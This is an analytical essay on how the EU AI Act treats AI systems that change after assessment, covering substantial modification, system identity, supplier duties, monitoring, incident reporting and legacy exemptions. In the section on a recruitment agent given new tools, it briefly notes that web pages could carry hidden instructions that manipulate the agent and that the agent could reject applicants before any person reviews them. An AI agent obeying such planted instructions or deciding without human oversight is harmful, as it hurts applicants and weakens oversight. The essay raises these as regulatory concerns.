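Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Much the same applies to other systems, because the definition of substantial modification covers only unforeseen changes.

How much protection this leaves depends on the plan. A provider that writes "we will update the model periodically" has covered every update without setting any limits. A useful plan would commit the provider to retraining every quarter on the same kind of data, testing each version on the same reserved cases, and withdrawing any version that exceeds the declared error rate or widens the gap between groups. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. Under internal control, no outsider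 reviews that choice or later checks whether the provider has kept to the plan.

Small updates can add up. If each of ten updates raises the error rate by 0.4 percentage points, a provider could regard each one as routine even though together they raise the rate from 6% to 10%. Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, but recognises that this would add to the burden. A less burdensome safeguard would be to compare each new version with the one originally assessed as well as with its predecessor.

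Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which would benefit from that reading. But he is right that companies may put off improvements if each one could mean a new assessment. He recommends listing examples of changes that count as substantial and changes that don't, as regulators already do for medical software. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a Commission notice that lists substantial modification among the topics of its planned guidelines.

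### What makes it the same system

The legal test assumes that people can agree on whether a system is still the same one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives an example where they can't. A hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds a new kind of explanation and fairness constraints for age. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider does not directly oversee. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree because the explanations no longer help them tell one patient's case from another's.

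Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps three things:

- its function;
- its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the requirements it must meet to perform that function properly;
- its "trustworthiness level", a combined score for how well it meets them.

The fairness constraints and explanations altered the triage system's profile, so by this test it is no longer the same system, unless the provider had determined the changes in advance. To avoid reacting to every fluctuation, he would divide the scores into broad bands and consider a new assessment when a system moves from one band to another.

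The combined score is the weak part of the proposal. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one dimension may be tolerable if the others remain high, but the Act's requirements apply separately. A triage system that treats older patients worse cannot make up for it by becoming more accurate for everyone else. Taken literally, the test would also count a system as new if it improved enough to reach a higher band. Using separate bands for each requirement, and requiring a new assessment only after a fall to a lower band, would avoid both problems.

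He is more persuasive in pointing out that the Act lacks a test for whether two systems on the market at the same time count as the same system. In his example, an airport authority considers two face-recognition systems from one vendor. They use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. The authority thinks they are the same product, but the vendor does not.

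That dispute is about money, but the same question can determine which systems a safety order covers. The triage provider has licensed its system to twelve institutions. If each has made its own changes, an authority that finds a fault in one must decide whether the other eleven have to be corrected too. A company that sells one hiring tool under three names could argue that a finding against one does not apply to the others. Ferrario also doubts that providers can foresee every permissible change, especially with generative AI, so the plans described above will sometimes fail to cover a change.

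### An agent with new tools

Suppose a provider assesses a recruitment agent for ranking CVs, then gives it three new tools without changing the model. The first lets it book interviews with candidates a recruiter has already chosen, which is probably a routine change.

The second tool lets the agent search the web for information about applicants. The agent may now find posts about someone's religion or pregnancy, which the provider never included in its tests, and a web page could contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent. The third tool lets it send rejection letters. The agent may now reject applicants before any person has looked at the ranking, which affects human oversight and arguably changes the agent's purpose from advising to deciding. Unless the provider planned and assessed the second and third tools at the start, both seem to require a new assessment.

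An agent can also change without any update, for example by accumulating memories of earlier tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It recommends that providers start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An assessor could then check the agent in use against this inventory and ask about any tool not listed.

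General-purpose assistants pose a harder problem because there may be no earlier assessment to compare them with. Schnurr describes a company whose personnel staff begin to use an ordinary assistant to compare job candidates. He also considers an agent that takes up a high-risk task by itself as part of a larger job. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider, but in these cases nobody may have decided to change the purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. This would bring more agents under the rules, but an authority would still have to work out who was responsible for them.

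### What suppliers have to share

A retailer that becomes a provider by modifying a hiring tool will need information that only the original provider has. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must supply, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

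Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components, including AI models, to agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. Breaches of either duty can now lead to fines. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company that has ruled out high-risk modifications must still help under Article 25(4) when its system becomes a component of a high-risk one.

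A more practical problem, according to Schnurr, is that the Act largely does not specify how companies should tell each other about modifications. The provider of a hiring tool would be wise to ask its model supplier for advance notice of updates, access to the new version for testing, and continued access to the old version for a period. A start-up may struggle to get these terms from a large supplier, although the threat of fines should help a little.

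### Monitoring and incident reports

Each provider's technical documentation must include a post-market monitoring plan that sets out how the provider will check that its system still complies. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Parliament and the Council wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. But an authority comparing ten hiring tools may then receive ten different sets of measurements. Ferrario instead recommends standardised reports that authorities can compare across providers and over time.

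Monitoring the error rate of the hiring tool is difficult because employers rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Recruiters could review a random sample of rejections. A change in the mix of applicants is a warning sign that is easier to monitor. For example, a rise from 10% to 40% in the share who trained abroad would be obvious. The provider could then recalculate the expected error rate, as in the table above, but it depends on the employer to share the applicant data.

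Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists a significant drop in accuracy as an example of an incident or malfunction. The drifting hiring tool would probably qualify, because it no longer performs as its provider declared. But the provider must report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. For hiring, that usually means a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and the Commission would limit this to significant interference on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates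 because of their ethnicity or gender. A tool that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants who trained abroad might not meet that threshold.

The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action, which is a fair concern given how few staff they may have. But the Commission also describes the reports as an early warning system, which should catch problems such as a slow drift that harms one group. Another weakness is that the deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that monitors badly will have less to report.

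After an incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs. A provider that retrains its system every night could routinely destroy evidence of the causes, so it should keep a copy of each version.

Authorities will also see only some of the reports. Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices have to report only incidents involving fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the same applies in essential sectors such as energy and water, where other EU laws already require reports. If the AI Office supervises a system, the provider reports to the Office, which must pass the relevant information to the authority in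 the provider's country. The Omnibus does not require the Office to inform the authority where the incident happened. If a tool from an Irish provider harmed applicants in Portugal, the Portuguese authority might hear about the harm late or not at all.

### What an authority can find out for itself

An authority does not have to rely entirely on these reports. It could keep a fixed set of invented CVs, submit them to a hiring tool every few months and compare the results. This would need few staff once the CVs existed, but it would detect only some kinds of change:

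| Cause of the change | What the provider's records should show | What the repeated test would show |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model | The new data and test results | Different answers to the same CVs |
| The system learns in use | Whether it has stayed within the planned limits | A gradual shift in the answers |
| A supplier updates the underlying model | The update, if the supplier announced it | Different answers, perhaps before the provider notices |
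| Different people apply | The shift, if employers pass on their data | Nothing |

The last row covers the drifting hiring tool. If the authority resubmitted the same CVs, it would get the same answers and conclude that nothing had changed. To find the problem, it would need the employer's data on who was applying, or enough complaints to make it ask for that data. If the tool uses a generative model, the authority would also have to submit each CV several times, because the answers can vary.

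### Systems already on the market

Many systems will have no assessment that could become outdated. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market or in use when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, if a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. The Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on most emotion recognition at work, also apply to old systems.

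According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, this exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell the tool to new customers in 2031 without an assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the first sale. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would reduce bias.

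The provider of an exempt system does not have to carry out a conformity assessment, write technical documentation, monitor the system under the Act or report serious incidents, so an authority that receives a complaint may find that the company has no file to hand over. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but the authorities that enforce them would have to build their cases without the records that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The drifting hiring tool would remain exempt even as its error rate rose from 6.5% to 11%, because its design had not changed.

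Proving that an exemption has ended may also be hard. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But that test depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial assessment, and an exempt system never had one. The provider may not have kept a record of the original design either. The phrase "type and model" raises the problem that Ferrario identified, because the recital does not explain when two versions of a program belong to the same model.

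There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Companies designed these systems lawfully, and some could not produce records of training data they collected years ago. Assessing every old system at once would also increase demand for notified bodies, as replacing old certificates did for medical devices. Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption within a few years anyway. It would also be awkward to apply different rules to identical copies of online software based on contract dates.

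These arguments justify a long transition better than a permanent exemption. A company that sells an old tool to a new customer in 2031 will have had years to prepare, and simple scoring models can stay in use for a long time without a redesign. When Parliament and the Council set a deadline for the public sector, they accepted that old systems could comply by a fixed date. A job centre's screening tool must therefore meet the requirements by August 2030, while a private recruitment agency can keep using an equally old one with no deadline.
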